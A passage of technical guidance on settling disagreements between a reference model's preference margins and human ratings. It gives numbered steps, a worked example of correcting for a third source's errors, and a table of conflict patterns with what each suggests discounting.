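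3. Sort the remaining pairs by topic and test each topic for conflict, remembering that a small sample may hide one.
4. Ask some raters to repeat their judgements with more time and access to sources.
5. Choose a third source that reaches its answers independently, and apply it to a random sample of each topic's pairs, including those on which the model and the raters agree. Solve for the three accuracies.
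6. Discount whichever source is less accurate on that topic. If it is the reference model, reduce the weight on its margin for those pairs. If it is the ratings, drop them or replace them with checked answers. Set the rule before looking at benchmark scores.

When the third source is known to be reliable, checking only the conflict pairs takes less work. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, independently of the other two, and agrees with the model on 81% of a sample of conflicts. Correcting for its errors gives (0.81 − 0.1) / 0.8, so the model is right in about 89% of them. With a sample of 100 conflicts, the standard error of that estimate would be about 5 percentage points.

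The table sets out what the common patterns suggest before a third source is available. It assumes that the questions have right answers.

| Pattern | What it suggests | What to discount |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict disappears after grouping answers by meaning | The reference margin reflected wording or length | The raw margin, but not the model's knowledge |
| Conflict shrinks sharply when raters take more care | Many ratings were slips or reactions to tone | The hurried ratings |
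| Conflict persists with experts who consult sources | The model is wrong on these questions | The reference model |
| Conflict clusters by topic | The model has a gap or misconception, or the raters share a bias | Neither, until a third source has checked that topic |
| Conflict grows with model size | Raters do worse than chance, or larger models repeat a popular error | The ratings, if a third source confirms that larger models are more accurate; otherwise the reference model |
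| Conflict shrinks with model size | The smaller model had not learned the subject | The smaller reference model |
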